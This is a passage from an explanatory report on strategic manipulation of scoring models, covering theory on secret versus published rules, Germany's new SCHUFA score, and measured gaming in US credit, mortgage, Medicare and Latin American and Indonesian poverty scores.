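Good applicants can do nothing or pay 5 to raise their scores. Bad applicants can pay 1 to fake or 5 to improve enough to repay. A loan is worth 50 to an applicant, and a lender earns 15 on a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Moderate lenders approve everybody, while strict lenders approve only good applicants who have raised their scores. If half of the applicants are good and the bad ones fake, a moderate lender loses 17.5 per applicant, so more lenders become strict. Good applicants then learn to raise their scores. Bad applicants go on faking, because strict lenders refuse them either way and faking costs less than improving. The strict lenders make no mistakes, but every good applicant has to pay 5 to get a loan.

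If more than 77% of applicants are good, moderate lenders make a profit despite lending to fakers, and the market can also stay moderate. Couto and colleagues compared markets with 100 lenders and 10 lenders, keeping the total of lenders and applicants at 300 and the share of good applicants at 80%. The market with 10 lenders was strict much more of the time. A moderate lender earns only 2 more per applicant than a strict one, so with their value of $s$ it copies a strict lender it looks at 49% of the time. By their formula, a single strict lender eventually converts all the moderate ones about 8% of the time in a market of 10 lenders, but less than 0.1% of the time in a market of 100. Strictness was most common with about 30 lenders, because in very small groups chance also makes it easier for a moderate rule to spread again. Even when moderate lenders could detect all faking and half of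 the applicants were good, a market with 10 lenders was strict about 14% of the time.

The earlier paper, which treats both populations as infinite, finds that faster retraining can lead to a state in which bad applicants mostly resort to faking. This may be because lenders who relax their rules quickly do so before seeing how applicants will exploit them. Zrnic and colleagues found that fast retraining can benefit both sides, but the subjects in their model learn to anticipate it, whereas the applicants in the earlier paper only copy what has worked.

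Couto and colleagues also found cycles when strict lenders offer *recourse*, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to get approved. Applicants follow the advice and improve, so lenders relax their rules. Faking then becomes more profitable and spreads, lenders tighten their rules, and their advice again leads applicants to improve. A lender's accuracy in such a market would rise and fall without any outside cause.

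In these models, the researchers chose the payoffs and the rules of imitation. They did not observe whether real lenders or borrowers behave this way.

### How far one firm can steer its subjects

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* distinguishes two ways for a deployer to reduce its error. It can *learn*, by fitting its current data better, or *steer*, by deploying a model that changes the data so that they are easier to predict. How much a deployer can gain by steering depends on how strongly people respond to its model.

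Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a measure of this in *Performative Power*. It is the largest average change that a firm could cause in its subjects' data by choosing a different rule:

$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U} \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),\, z_f(u)\big)\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of subjects, $z(u)$ is subject $u$'s data under the current rule, and $z_f(u)$ is what her data would be under rule $f$. In the theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and competition reduces it.

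When a lone lender raises its cut-off from 650 to 700, the recorded scores of the 200 applicants change by 12.75 points on average. Some applicants give up faking and others start. If a rival offers the same loan at 650, raising the cut-off changes no scores, because everyone who would have to fake more goes to the rival. The lender can still change scores by lowering its cut-off, but only until it starts losing money on defaulters.

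A small lender in a crowded market therefore causes little strategic drift by itself, but may see a lot of drift caused by larger lenders. Performative power can be estimated from the effect of a firm's choices on behaviour, without a full model of the market. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner suggest using cases where a platform shows two similar items in different positions, and comparing how much attention each gets.

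## Keeping the model secret or publishing it

A deployer can try to prevent manipulation by keeping its model secret, since people who don't know how the model works can't tailor their inputs to it. In the lender example, the 200 applicants will repay if their true score is at least 600. If none of them knew that the score mattered, the lender could use a cut-off of 600 and make no mistakes, and good applicants would not have to fake 50 points to get a loan. Secrecy can also be valuable in practice. In the Kenyan experiment by Björkegren and colleagues, publishing a standard rule cut its performance by 23%.

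But secrets leak, and subjects can learn a hidden rule from its decisions. A malware author who has a copy of a detector with a single cut-off between 500 and 699 can find the cut-off in eight tests, because each test can rule out half of the remaining values. Loan applicants cannot do this, since every application takes time and may lower their scores, but they can pool their results. If 40 applicants picked at random from the 200 tell one another their scores and whether they got a loan, the highest refused score and the lowest approved one will typically be about 10 points apart. A paid adviser with 40 clients could work out the same thing alone.

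A formula with dozens of inputs takes many more examples to reconstruct, but people have tried. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions a German campaign that asked the public to donate data to help work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the country's largest credit bureau. It also points to the large amount of online advice on how to raise a credit score.

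### The price of opacity

Subjects who reconstruct a model from examples will usually get it slightly wrong. Ghalme and colleagues asked whether their errors help or harm the deployer. In their theory, the deployer uses a strategy-robust rule $f$, meaning one designed to be accurate after subjects have responded to it, but keeps it secret. Subjects see a sample of past cases with the decisions, fit their own estimate $\hat f$, and make their best response to that estimate. If $\Delta_{\hat f}(x)$ denotes the inputs a subject ends up with and $h(x)$ her true label, the deployer's error is

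$$\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) = \Pr\big[f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x)) \neq h(x)\big].$$

The *price of opacity* is the difference between this error and the error the deployer would have made if it had published the rule:

$$\mathrm{POP} = \mathrm{err}(f,\hat f) - \mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

If the price is positive, the deployer would do better to publish.

Suppose that the lender's 200 applicants, who will each fake up to 50 points, all misjudge a secret cut-off by 5 points in the same direction. The lender then makes this many mistakes:

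| Cut-off | Published | Secret, guesses 5 too low | Secret, guesses 5 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 0 | 45 |
| 650 | 0 | 50 | 5 |

If the cut-off is 650 and applicants think it is 645, they stop at 645, and the lender refuses all 50 good borrowers with true scores from 600 to 649. The real and imagined rules disagree about only five of the original scores, those from 645 to 649. Ghalme and colleagues use the term *enlargement set* for the subjects who get a different decision because they responded to the wrong rule, and here it is ten times as large as the original disagreement. Each extra point takes effort or money, so subjects stop as soon as they think they have done enough. They gather at the imagined cut-off, and a small error about where it lies changes the decision for all of them.

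Anyone accepted under a secret rule would also be accepted if the same rule were published. A subject who knows the rule will find a worthwhile way to get accepted if there is one, and a subject who is guessing can at best do the same. Whether secrecy helps the deployer therefore depends on who is refused because of it. With a lax cut-off of 600, these are future defaulters, but with a cut-off of 650, which already allows for gaming, they are good customers. A lender that both raises its cut-off and keeps it secret can therefore do worse than a lender that does only one of these.

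Ghalme and colleagues proved that the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the deployer's error under a published rule. The published rule would have misclassified everyone in the set whom the secret rule classifies correctly, so these people cannot outnumber the published rule's mistakes. When the set is more than twice as large as that error, they make up less than half of the set, and secrecy adds more mistakes than it removes.

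Their experiments used synthetic data and a large set of loan requests. The price of opacity could be large, though in some cases it was negative. Secrecy disproportionately harmed people with few social connections, presumably because they know of fewer decisions to learn from. All these comparisons hold the deployer's rule fixed. If the deployer knew what subjects believed, it could design its rule around those beliefs, and most of the standard theory would still apply. But a deployer that keeps its rule secret usually cannot know what subjects believe about it.

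### Secrecy while the rule keeps changing

Some deployers reveal old rules but not the current one, as universities do when they publish the previous year's cut-off. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) compares this practice with full disclosure. In its model, subjects arrive one at a time, and after each decision the deployer learns the true label and may change its classifier. If the current classifier is secret, subjects respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones, in which each classifier counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one that followed it. At $\gamma = 0.9$, subjects remember roughly the last ten classifiers.

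In the manipulation graph, let $k_{\text{out}}$ be the largest number of nodes that a subject can reach from one starting point, and $k_{\text{in}}$ the largest number of starting points from which subjects can reach the same node. Let $L$ be the number of mistakes that a deployer cannot avoid in the worst case if nobody manipulates, which for a list of 1,024 candidate classifiers is at most 10. One of the candidates is assumed to be perfect once subjects respond to it. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the worst-case numbers of mistakes are

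$$\text{published: } k_{\text{out}}L, \qquad \text{secret: at most } \frac{k_{\text{in}}\,k_{\text{out}}\,L}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $L = 10$, $k_{\text{out}} = 5$, $k_{\text{in}} = 20$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, these come to 50 and 10,000. The second figure is an upper bound. Shao and colleagues proved that each of the two extra factors is unavoidable in some settings, but not that both are ever unavoidable at once.

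The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because subjects keep responding to old classifiers after the deployer has corrected them. The factor $k_{\text{in}}$ arises because the deployer loses information about the subjects it refuses. Subjects who know the classifier and cannot get accepted don't change their inputs, so the deployer sees the true inputs of everyone it refuses. If subjects have to guess, they may change their inputs and still be refused, and the deployer then cannot tell which of up to $k_{\text{in}}$ possible true inputs a refused subject had.

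These bounds are for the worst case and apply to deployers that do not randomise and are still learning. A deployer that used the perfect classifier from the first round would make no mistakes in either setting. Subjects in this model also know every past classifier exactly, so the result is not an argument against keeping a model secret when nobody can find out how it works.

### Publishing part of the rule

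A deployer can also publish a list of possible rules that includes the real one, or make its decisions partly random. Shao and colleagues mention earlier work on both. An invented example shows how such partial disclosure can work better for the deployer than full disclosure or full secrecy.

Suppose a lender can check only one document per applicant, chosen from ten kinds. It approves anyone who has the document it asks for, if that document passes the check. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. People who will repay can obtain each document at a cost of 0.15, while people who will default must forge it at a cost of 0.40. An applicant prepares a document only if it adds more to her chance of a loan than it costs her.

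| What the lender publishes | Chance of a loan added by each document | Who prepares documents |
|---|---|---|
| The document it will check | 100% | Everyone |
| A shortlist of two | 50% | Everyone |
| A shortlist of four | 25% | Only those who will repay |
| Nothing | 10% | Nobody |

With a shortlist of four, the people who will repay prepare all four documents at a total cost of 0.60, and the lender classifies everyone correctly. Any shortlist of three to six documents would work. The lender has to make a fresh pick from the list for each applicant, because if it always checked the tax return, applicants would soon learn this from one another. The advantage also depends on the lender being able to check only one document, since a lender that could check four could openly demand all four and get the same result.

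### Court rulings on credit scores

SCHUFA, a private company, has moved from keeping its scoring secret to publishing it. It holds data on about 68 million people, almost the whole adult population of Germany, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German federation of consumer organisations. Until March 2026 it sold separate scores to six industries and showed consumers a different one, so people could not see the score their bank saw. taz's *Die Schufa will neu punkten* reports that SCHUFA defended its secrecy partly by arguing that people could otherwise manipulate their scores. In 2022 SCHUFA released a score simulator, which Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) criticised as superficial.

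Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice then made secrecy harder to defend. In December 2023, the court held in case C-634/21 that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the EU's data protection law, if a lender relies on the score heavily enough. The people concerned can then demand human review and contest the decision. In February 2025, the court ruled in case C-203/22 on what they are entitled to know. In *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*, Huertas reads the court's rulings as requiring an intelligible account of the main factors, their relative weight and the general method, though not necessarily the full algorithm. A consumer lawyer quoted in Leitz's *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score* says a bureau has to state which personal data it holds and how they affect the score.

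Germany is adding its own rule, section 37a of its data protection act, which vzbv expects to strengthen these rights from November 2026. Blasek (2025) summarised a draft that would have made bureaus disclose the data they use and the weights of the most influential criteria. She also notes that SCHUFA dates its move towards openness to 2022, before either judgment. In October, Hartmann (2026) reported in *Schufa* that Germany's Federal Court of Justice was hearing a case about the score.

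In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses an application to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. An applicant who learns that she had too many recent credit inquiries knows to wait before applying again, but not how much waiting would help.

Relative weights are more useful to someone who wants to game a linear score, because they show her where to direct her effort. She also needs to know her lender's cut-off to work out how much effort is enough, but neither the EU rules as Huertas describes them nor a list of reasons for refusal would normally reveal it.

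### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA introduced a score of 100 to 999 points built from twelve criteria. Counts of the inputs it used before range from about 100 to more than 250. SCHUFA provides an explanation tool and says that people will be able to calculate the score from their own data without any statistical knowledge. The points for the criteria, as mobiFlip's *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* lists them, add up to exactly 999:

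| Criterion | Most points | How to get them |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 264 | None on record |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards, past 12 months | 117 | None |
| Inquiries outside banking, past 12 months | 99 | At most one |
| Age of current address | 94 | 20 years |
| Age of oldest credit card | 81 | 15 years |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 69 | 20 years |
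| New instalment loans, past 12 months | 66 | None |
| Longest remaining term of instalment loans | 61 | No loan or a short term |
| Property loan | 55 | Has one |
| Identity check | 38 | Done |
| Most recent revolving credit line | 36 | None, or at least two years old |
| Status of instalment loans | 19 | Paid off as agreed |

A person with an unsettled default gets no score. Once she settles it, she immediately gets 100 of the 264 points, rising to 135 after a year and 152 after two. Scores of at least 776 count as excellent, at least 709 as good and at least 642 as acceptable. About 62% of people are in the top class.

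SCHUFA says it replaced its old scores, which dated from 2016, because consumers wanted transparency and because their behaviour had changed, with more small loans and more use of comparison websites. The change in behaviour, as SCHUFA describes it, is ordinary drift. Under the old bank score, every credit card inquiry through a comparison website counted separately. Several inquiries within 28 days now count as one, and SCHUFA says it has cut the weight of inquiries from 40% to around 20%. The new weight is consistent with the published points, since the two inquiry criteria account for 216 of the 999.

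### How easily people could game the new score

The applicant from the report's first example, who opens two credit cards she does not need, would lower her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card and none to people whose first card is less than six months old. After a year she would get 23 points, still one fewer than without a card, and the inquiries would also have lowered her score.

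Just over half of the total, 508 points, comes from payment defaults and the ages of the address, oldest card and oldest bank contract. Nobody can improve these inputs much within a few months. A person can earn another 282 points by avoiding inquiries, new contracts and new loans for a year. If she gives up borrowing, she may well become a safer customer, but if she only postpones it until after the credit check, she is gaming the score. People who can wait a year are probably in better financial shape than people who cannot, so this gaming might even help the score separate the two groups. The identity check offers a simpler way to gain points. It adds 38, more than half the width of the "good" class, but makes nobody more likely to repay.

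In *Can I improve my scores*, SCHUFA now advises people to raise their scores by paying bills on time, taking out one large loan instead of several small ones, keeping financial products for a long time, and applying for new ones close together. Paying on time is improvement, but combining loans or grouping applications can raise the score of someone whose debts and income have not changed. SCHUFA does not appear to have publicly explained why its earlier worry about manipulation no longer applies.

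SCHUFA does maintain that the new score predicts well, and Huertas reports that corporate customers' tests confirmed this. Companies could test the score from April 2025, almost a year before consumers could calculate it. Tests on data from that period are evidence that twelve inputs can replace a much larger set, but not that they will still predict well once people try to change them to raise their scores. SCHUFA reports that 83% of consumers stayed in the same score class, while 9% moved up and 8% moved down.

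The benefit of gaming is still limited, because most companies have not switched to the published score. SCHUFA said that around 25% of the companies that had used its industry scores had switched, including eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expected this to rise to about 50%, including 25 of the largest 100, by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain approval first, and the transition period runs to the end of 2028. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* found that SCHUFA also had unpublished models, including a mortgage score. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026) reports that companies can obtain additional credit data on request, and that SCHUFA denies a lack of transparency. In effect, Germany has partial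 disclosure, though nobody seems to have designed it to deter gaming.

The best available evidence of how people have responded comes from complaints brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, which vzbv analysed. Some people said they felt forced to consider the score when deciding whether to switch providers or sign contracts. Others could not work out why their scores had fallen or how to raise them, even though the criteria were public. One man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts scored 695, which is only "acceptable". The advice centres recorded these cases because they were striking, and vzbv warns that they do not show how common such experiences are. Staying with an expensive bank to protect a score is a response to the model, but it is unclear whether this makes the score less accurate.

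Researchers have recorded gaming in other credit systems, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of it under SCHUFA's new score. SCHUFA is well placed to measure it because, until the end of 2028, it can calculate both the old secret scores and the new public one for the same people, under the same economic conditions, and compare them with later defaults. If the public score lost accuracy faster than the old ones, mainly through the criteria that people can change within a year, that would be evidence of strategic drift. The comparison would be imperfect because the old and new scores share some inputs, so a person who delays an application to raise one may also raise the other.

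## Manipulation measured in credit, benefit and insurance scores

Economists have looked for gaming in several scoring systems, including US credit scores, poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia, and the formula the US government uses to pay private health insurers. Controlled experiments were rare, so most economists used timing or comparison groups to infer whether people had responded to a rule. The studies also measure different things, and few check predictions against outcomes. When people report different inputs after learning a formula, its predictions may become much worse or hardly change.

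### Renting a stranger's credit history

The holder of a US credit card can add an *authorised user*, who may spend on the account but does not have to pay the bill. The account's whole history then appears on the authorised user's credit record, including the years before she was added. Since 1975 lenders have had to report such accounts for spouses and consider them when judging an application, because women had complained that credit bureaus recorded joint accounts only in their husbands' names. But lenders generally report all authorised users without identifying which are spouses, so a scoring model cannot distinguish a spouse from a stranger.

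From 2007, companies sold places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as *piggybacking*. The buyer pays a fee, part of which goes to the account holder, and never receives a card or an account number. This is pure gaming, since the buyer gets years of good payment history without becoming more likely to repay.

In *Credit Where None is Due?* (2010), the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner estimated how much a buyer could gain. They built a scoring model from a national sample of 2003 credit records and expressed each score as a percentile. They then added an imaginary account to each of 232,467 records. Each account was 16 years old, with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no missed payments.

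| Group | Average gain in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.9 |
| People with at most two accounts of their own | 19.4 |
| People whose oldest account was under two years old | 22.4 |

The extra account moved more than a quarter of subprime borrowers, those with the lowest scores, into the next class up, but only 7.9% of subprime borrowers who had fallen behind at least twice in the past two years. Piggybacking therefore helps people with little credit history most, and does much less for people with a bad one.

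These gains are simulated, and Avery and colleagues did not count how many people bought places. Their data predate the companies, so most of the authorised users were presumably relatives or friends of the account holder. The accounts raised these users' scores by only 0.49 points on average. In 2007 the rating agency Fitch pointed to authorised-user accounts on the records of high-scoring borrowers who had defaulted on mortgages. But over a third of the people in the Federal Reserve sample had at least one such account, so some defaulters would have one even if nobody had bought a place.

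Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, responded by giving authorised-user accounts less weight in a new version, FICO 08. A rival, VantageScore, ignored them altogether. Avery and colleagues tested the stricter policy by refitting their model without these accounts. They measured accuracy by the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the percentages of good and bad borrowers who fall below it. The gap shrank only from 57.1 to 57.0 points, so a deployer could close this loophole with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Authorised users with few accounts of their own would be affected more, since their scores fell by about 5 points on average and the model lost more accuracy for people with short or thin records.

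### Phone-based lending in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya score many customers on their use of mobile phones and mobile money. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving in digital accounts. Some of that saving may have been improvement rather than manipulation, because people with savings are better able to repay.

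Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, describe nine months of fieldwork among people who build and use credit scores in Nairobi. Citing earlier research, they report that borrowers change SIM cards or take out new digital loans to refinance old ones, and they attribute default rates that have reached 40% on digital loans to these practices. But annual interest rates on such loans can exceed 100%, which could cause many defaults among people who have never changed a SIM card, so the 40% does not measure gaming. The fieldwork is still recent evidence that borrowers do more than passively accept a score.

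### The cluster of mortgages above 620

US mortgage data from before the financial crisis contain a surplus of cases just past a cut-off, without a matching rise in quality. Borrowers probably did not cause this surplus, although such a pattern would normally suggest that subjects had manipulated their inputs to pass the cut-off.

In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, cautioned against lending to people with FICO scores below 620. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2008) examined more than a million home loans from 2001 to 2006, all of which lenders had sold for *securitisation*, in which a financial firm bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. Among loans with little documentation of the borrower's finances, there were more than twice as many just above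 620 as just below. The loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average rate of 5%, although their higher scores should have made them slightly safer.

Keys and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that borrowers had manipulated their scores. In the whole population, the distribution of scores is smooth around 620. Raising a score usually takes three to six months, and it is hard to aim for a particular number. When Georgia and New Jersey passed strict laws against predatory lending, the difference in defaults shrank. It returned soon after the laws were revoked, probably too soon for borrowers to have adjusted their scores.

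Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders responded to the cut-off. A lender could sell a loan more easily if the borrower's score was above 620, so it had less reason to check the borrower carefully. For borrowers who fully documented their finances, the number of loans rose with a similar jump at a score of 600, but defaults did not jump significantly. This fits the explanation, since a lender has less to find out itself when the borrower provides full documents.

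*Securitization and Moral Hazard*, by Bubb and Kaufman, disputes the role of securitisation. In data that include loans the lenders kept, the number of loans and the default rate both jump at scores of 620 and 660, but the share of loans sold does not. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders were following Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guidelines to check applicants below these scores more carefully. The jumps continued in 2008 and 2009, after private buyers had left the market. A later study by Keys, Seru and Vig, *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), also included loans that banks had kept, and again found that securitisation affected how lenders screened subprime borrowers with little documentation.

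Bubb and Kaufman have the better evidence on the cut-off, because the earlier study's main data contain only loans that lenders sold and so cannot show whether a loan above 620 was more likely to be sold. But on both accounts, the cluster came from lenders' decisions about whom to check. Anyone looking for gaming in approved borrowers' scores therefore also needs the scores of all applicants.

### Default models that stopped working

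Securitisation may also have undermined the models that investors used to judge mortgages. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009), a draft of an article published in 2015, distinguishes hard from soft information about borrowers. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of a loan relative to the value of the house, is easy to verify and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by asking questions and looking closely, for instance that an applicant may soon lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of her house.

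A lender has good reason to collect soft information when the hard information is ambiguous, but only if it keeps the loan. Investors who buy loans cannot verify soft information, so they set their price by the hard information alone.

Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 5% chance of default and the other 20 have a 40% chance. A lender interviews everyone and turns the 20 away, so investors see a default rate of 5% at that score. Later the lender starts selling its loans, stops interviewing and lends to all 100. On average, 12 of them now default: 4 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. A model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 5%, so it underestimates defaults even though nobody has altered a score.

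In this case the subject is the lender, since investors use their model to judge its loans and it gains from a favourable prediction. The lender stops doing unrecorded work that the link between inputs and defaults depended on. This is not gaming in the strict sense, because the lender changes no input. It still causes strategic drift, although the rise of securitisation that triggered it had outside causes, including strong demand from investors.

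Rajan and colleagues studied securitised subprime mortgages from 1997 to 2006, when the share of new subprime loans that lenders sold for securitisation rose from about 30% to almost 85%. They first checked whether lenders had come to rely more on hard information. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in interest rates among 1997 loans, but almost 50% among 2006 loans. Interest rates for borrowers with the same score also became more alike, especially at low scores, where soft information matters most. More accurate credit scores could explain part of this, but they should not have made default predictions worse.

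They then fitted a logistic regression to loans from 1997 to 2000, when securitisation was less common. The model used a borrower's credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation to predict whether she would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults for loans from every year between 2001 and 2006, and the error grew. Of the loans from 2004, 13.9% defaulted, 7.8 percentage points more than predicted. The errors were largest for people with low scores and small down payments. In November 2007 the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its own model's predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60%.

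Falling house prices are an obvious alternative explanation. To test it, Rajan and colleagues gave the model the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. They also refitted the model for each year on all earlier loans. The table gives the actual default rate minus the predicted rate, in percentage points.

| Year of loan | Fitted to 1997–2000 | Refitted on all earlier years | Refitted and given later house prices |
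|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Investors could not have refitted a model this quickly, because the two-year default record of loans made in 2004 was not complete until the end of 2006. In practice, their errors would have been closer to those in the first column.

House prices account for 3.4 points of the refitted model's error on loans from 2005 and 9 points of its error on loans from 2006. The change in lenders' behaviour might explain the remaining 4.9 and 6.1 points. Those figures could easily overstate its effect, because the model was fitted to years in which prices mostly rose and may have underestimated the damage from a fall. For loans from 2001 to 2004, prices were still rising over the following two years, and including prices made little difference to the errors.

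Two other comparisons support the idea that lenders had become less careful. A model fitted to low-documentation loans from the late 1990s predicted defaults on similar loans from 1999 and 2000 with an average error near zero, so such models did not fail every year. From 2003 onwards, errors were larger for borrowers with little documentation than for fully documented borrowers, who lived mostly in the same areas and faced the same housing market. For 2001 and 2002, the errors did not differ significantly between the two groups, which makes the explanation less convincing for those years.

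Rajan and colleagues also considered whether borrowers had inflated their credit scores. If borrowers had done so only long enough to get a loan, their scores should have dropped soon afterwards, especially among those with low scores and little documentation, for whom the model's errors were largest. In a separate dataset, drops within a year were instead more common among borrowers with high scores, and documentation made no difference. This is reasonable evidence against short-lived manipulation, but it doesn't rule out manipulation that kept scores high for longer than a year.

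### The same failure without securitisation

In *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, Kiefer and Mayock (2020) offer a different explanation for why default models fail. They used millions of US mortgages from 2004 to 2016, including loans that lenders had kept. They fitted models to each year's loans and tested them on the loans of every other year, using both logistic regression and a random forest, a more flexible method that combines the votes of many decision trees.

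Both methods quickly became inaccurate outside the years they were trained on, including for loans made after 2008, when the private securitisation that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. Two-year default rates fell from about 12% for loans made in 2007 to 1.4% for home-purchase loans and 0.5% for refinancing loans made in 2015. Kiefer and Mayock attribute the failures mainly to ordinary drift in the relation between what a lender knows when it makes a loan and what later happens to the borrower's finances and the value of her house.

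Their results make it unsafe to infer from a large failure that somebody has responded to the model, because ordinary drift can ruin a mortgage lending model within a few years without strategic behaviour. They do not refute the comparison by documentation, which compares two kinds of loan under the same economic conditions. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting a model to a mixture of good and bad years generally made logistic regression more stable but did little for the random forest. Such a mixture would not prepare a model for a response that lenders had never made before.

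### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

Governments that cannot observe people's incomes often estimate poverty from facts an interviewer can ask about or see, such as the materials of a house or the appliances in it. Colombia combined such facts into a score, and households below a threshold qualified for social programmes. Local officials organised the interviews. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) compared scores from before and after the government gave these officials the formula in the late 1990s. Afterwards, far more households scored just below the threshold than just above it. This gap had not existed before, and a real change in poverty is unlikely to have produced one exactly at the threshold.

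Björkegren and colleagues report that the manipulation corresponded to 7% of the national health and social security budget. They also repeat anecdotes from the Colombian study about people who hid their possessions or borrowed and lent children. But families could not have placed themselves so precisely without knowing the formula, whereas an official who knew it could adjust a few answers. Officials also had a motive, because the break was larger where mayoral elections were closely contested.

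*The (Lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2018) reports a nationwide experiment, run with the Indonesian government, in which households themselves had the opportunity to respond. In randomly chosen provinces, the census that determined eligibility for benefits included extra questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards. Households were not told how much a television would count against them, but they could guess that owning one would make them look less poor.

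In a separate survey about six months later, people in these provinces reported 16% fewer flat-screen televisions than people elsewhere. Television sales did not change, so households had evidently kept buying televisions but become less willing to report them. The difference in reported ownership later faded. SIM card ownership did not change.

Hiding a television from an interviewer takes almost no effort, while going without one means losing something the family wants. The effect on a poverty score would probably have been small. If 25 in 100 households owned a flat-screen television, 21 would report it, and the other four would look poorer on one question among many. Because the provinces were chosen at random, this is the most reliable estimate of a response in any of these cases, but it measures what people said about an input, not how well the score identified the poor.

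### Diagnoses in Medicare Advantage

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and some disabled people, lets members choose a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a monthly amount for each member. To discourage insurers from avoiding sick people, a published formula adjusts this amount for age, sex and the diagnoses that doctors recorded in the previous year. An additional diagnosis can raise the payment even if the patient's treatment costs no more. Recording more diagnoses, or more serious ones, to raise the payment is known as *upcoding*.

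The government estimates the formula from patients in traditional Medicare, where diagnoses don't affect most payments, and then applies it to private plans, whose payments do depend on diagnoses. An insurer that reviews old medical records or sends nurses to members' homes may find illnesses that a doctor in traditional Medicare would not have recorded. Some of these diagnoses are false or exaggerated, but even a correct one can make the formula predict too high a cost if similar patients in the traditional Medicare data had the same illness without a record of it.

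Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, compared counties where private plans had grown at different rates, because healthier people may prefer private plans and this would distort a direct comparison of private and traditional Medicare members. If people only moved from one kind of insurance to the other, the average health of a county's older residents would stay the same, and so should their average risk score. But average scores rose where private plans gained members. If a tenth of a county's members switched to plans that raised their scores by 10%, for example, the county's average would rise by about 1%. From such changes, they estimated that the same person had a risk score 6% to 16% higher in a private plan than in traditional Medicare, and calculated that this cost the government billions of dollars.

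The government now reduces all Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% to allow for differences in coding. A uniform reduction can correct the average inflation of scores, but it overpays insurers that upcode heavily and underpays those that upcode little. This is an example of the muddled-information problem. A revision of the formula, phased in from 2024 to 2026, also removed payment for several diagnoses that leave doctors and insurers much discretion, including protein-calorie malnutrition and angina.

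### Where manipulation was large

The cases differ most in who was able to respond, and in how much that person or firm knew about the rule.

| Who could respond | What they knew | What they changed | Estimated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| US borrowers without much credit history | That old accounts raise a score | Their recorded account history | About 20 percentile points in a simulation; actual use unknown |
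| US mortgage lenders | Which facts investors paid for | How carefully they checked borrowers | At most about 5 to 6 points of the default rate for 2005–2006 loans, after allowing for house prices |
| Colombian officials | The full formula | Households' recorded answers | 7% of the health and social security budget |
| Indonesian households | One new question | Their answers about televisions | 16% fewer reported, for a time |
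| US health insurers | The full formula | Recorded diagnoses | Risk scores 6% to 16% higher |

The officials, insurers and mortgage lenders all handled records for many other people. An insurer that learns which diagnoses bring in extra money can apply that knowledge to every member, every year, so it can afford to employ specialists. An Indonesian family could use its guess only once, for a benefit it might still not receive. If these cases are typical, a deployer should worry more about the organisations that fill in the data than about the individuals the model describes.

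Manipulation also depends on how much effort or money it takes. In the responses that researchers observed, people mostly wrote something down, left something out or did less work. Only in Indonesia could researchers compare an answer with the behaviour behind it, and there people changed their answers about televisions without changing their behaviour. Piggybacking also changes only a record, but the buyer has to find a company and pay it, which probably makes the practice less common than the potential gain would suggest.

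Even when the stakes are high, there is little gaming of inputs that the deployer can easily check. Medicare can verify a member's age, so insurers have little scope to inflate it, but a mild or doubtful diagnosis is a matter of judgement. Investors could check a borrower's credit score but not whether anyone had interviewed her. Credit bureaus could stop most piggybacking without changing the scoring formula if lenders reported which authorised users were spouses.

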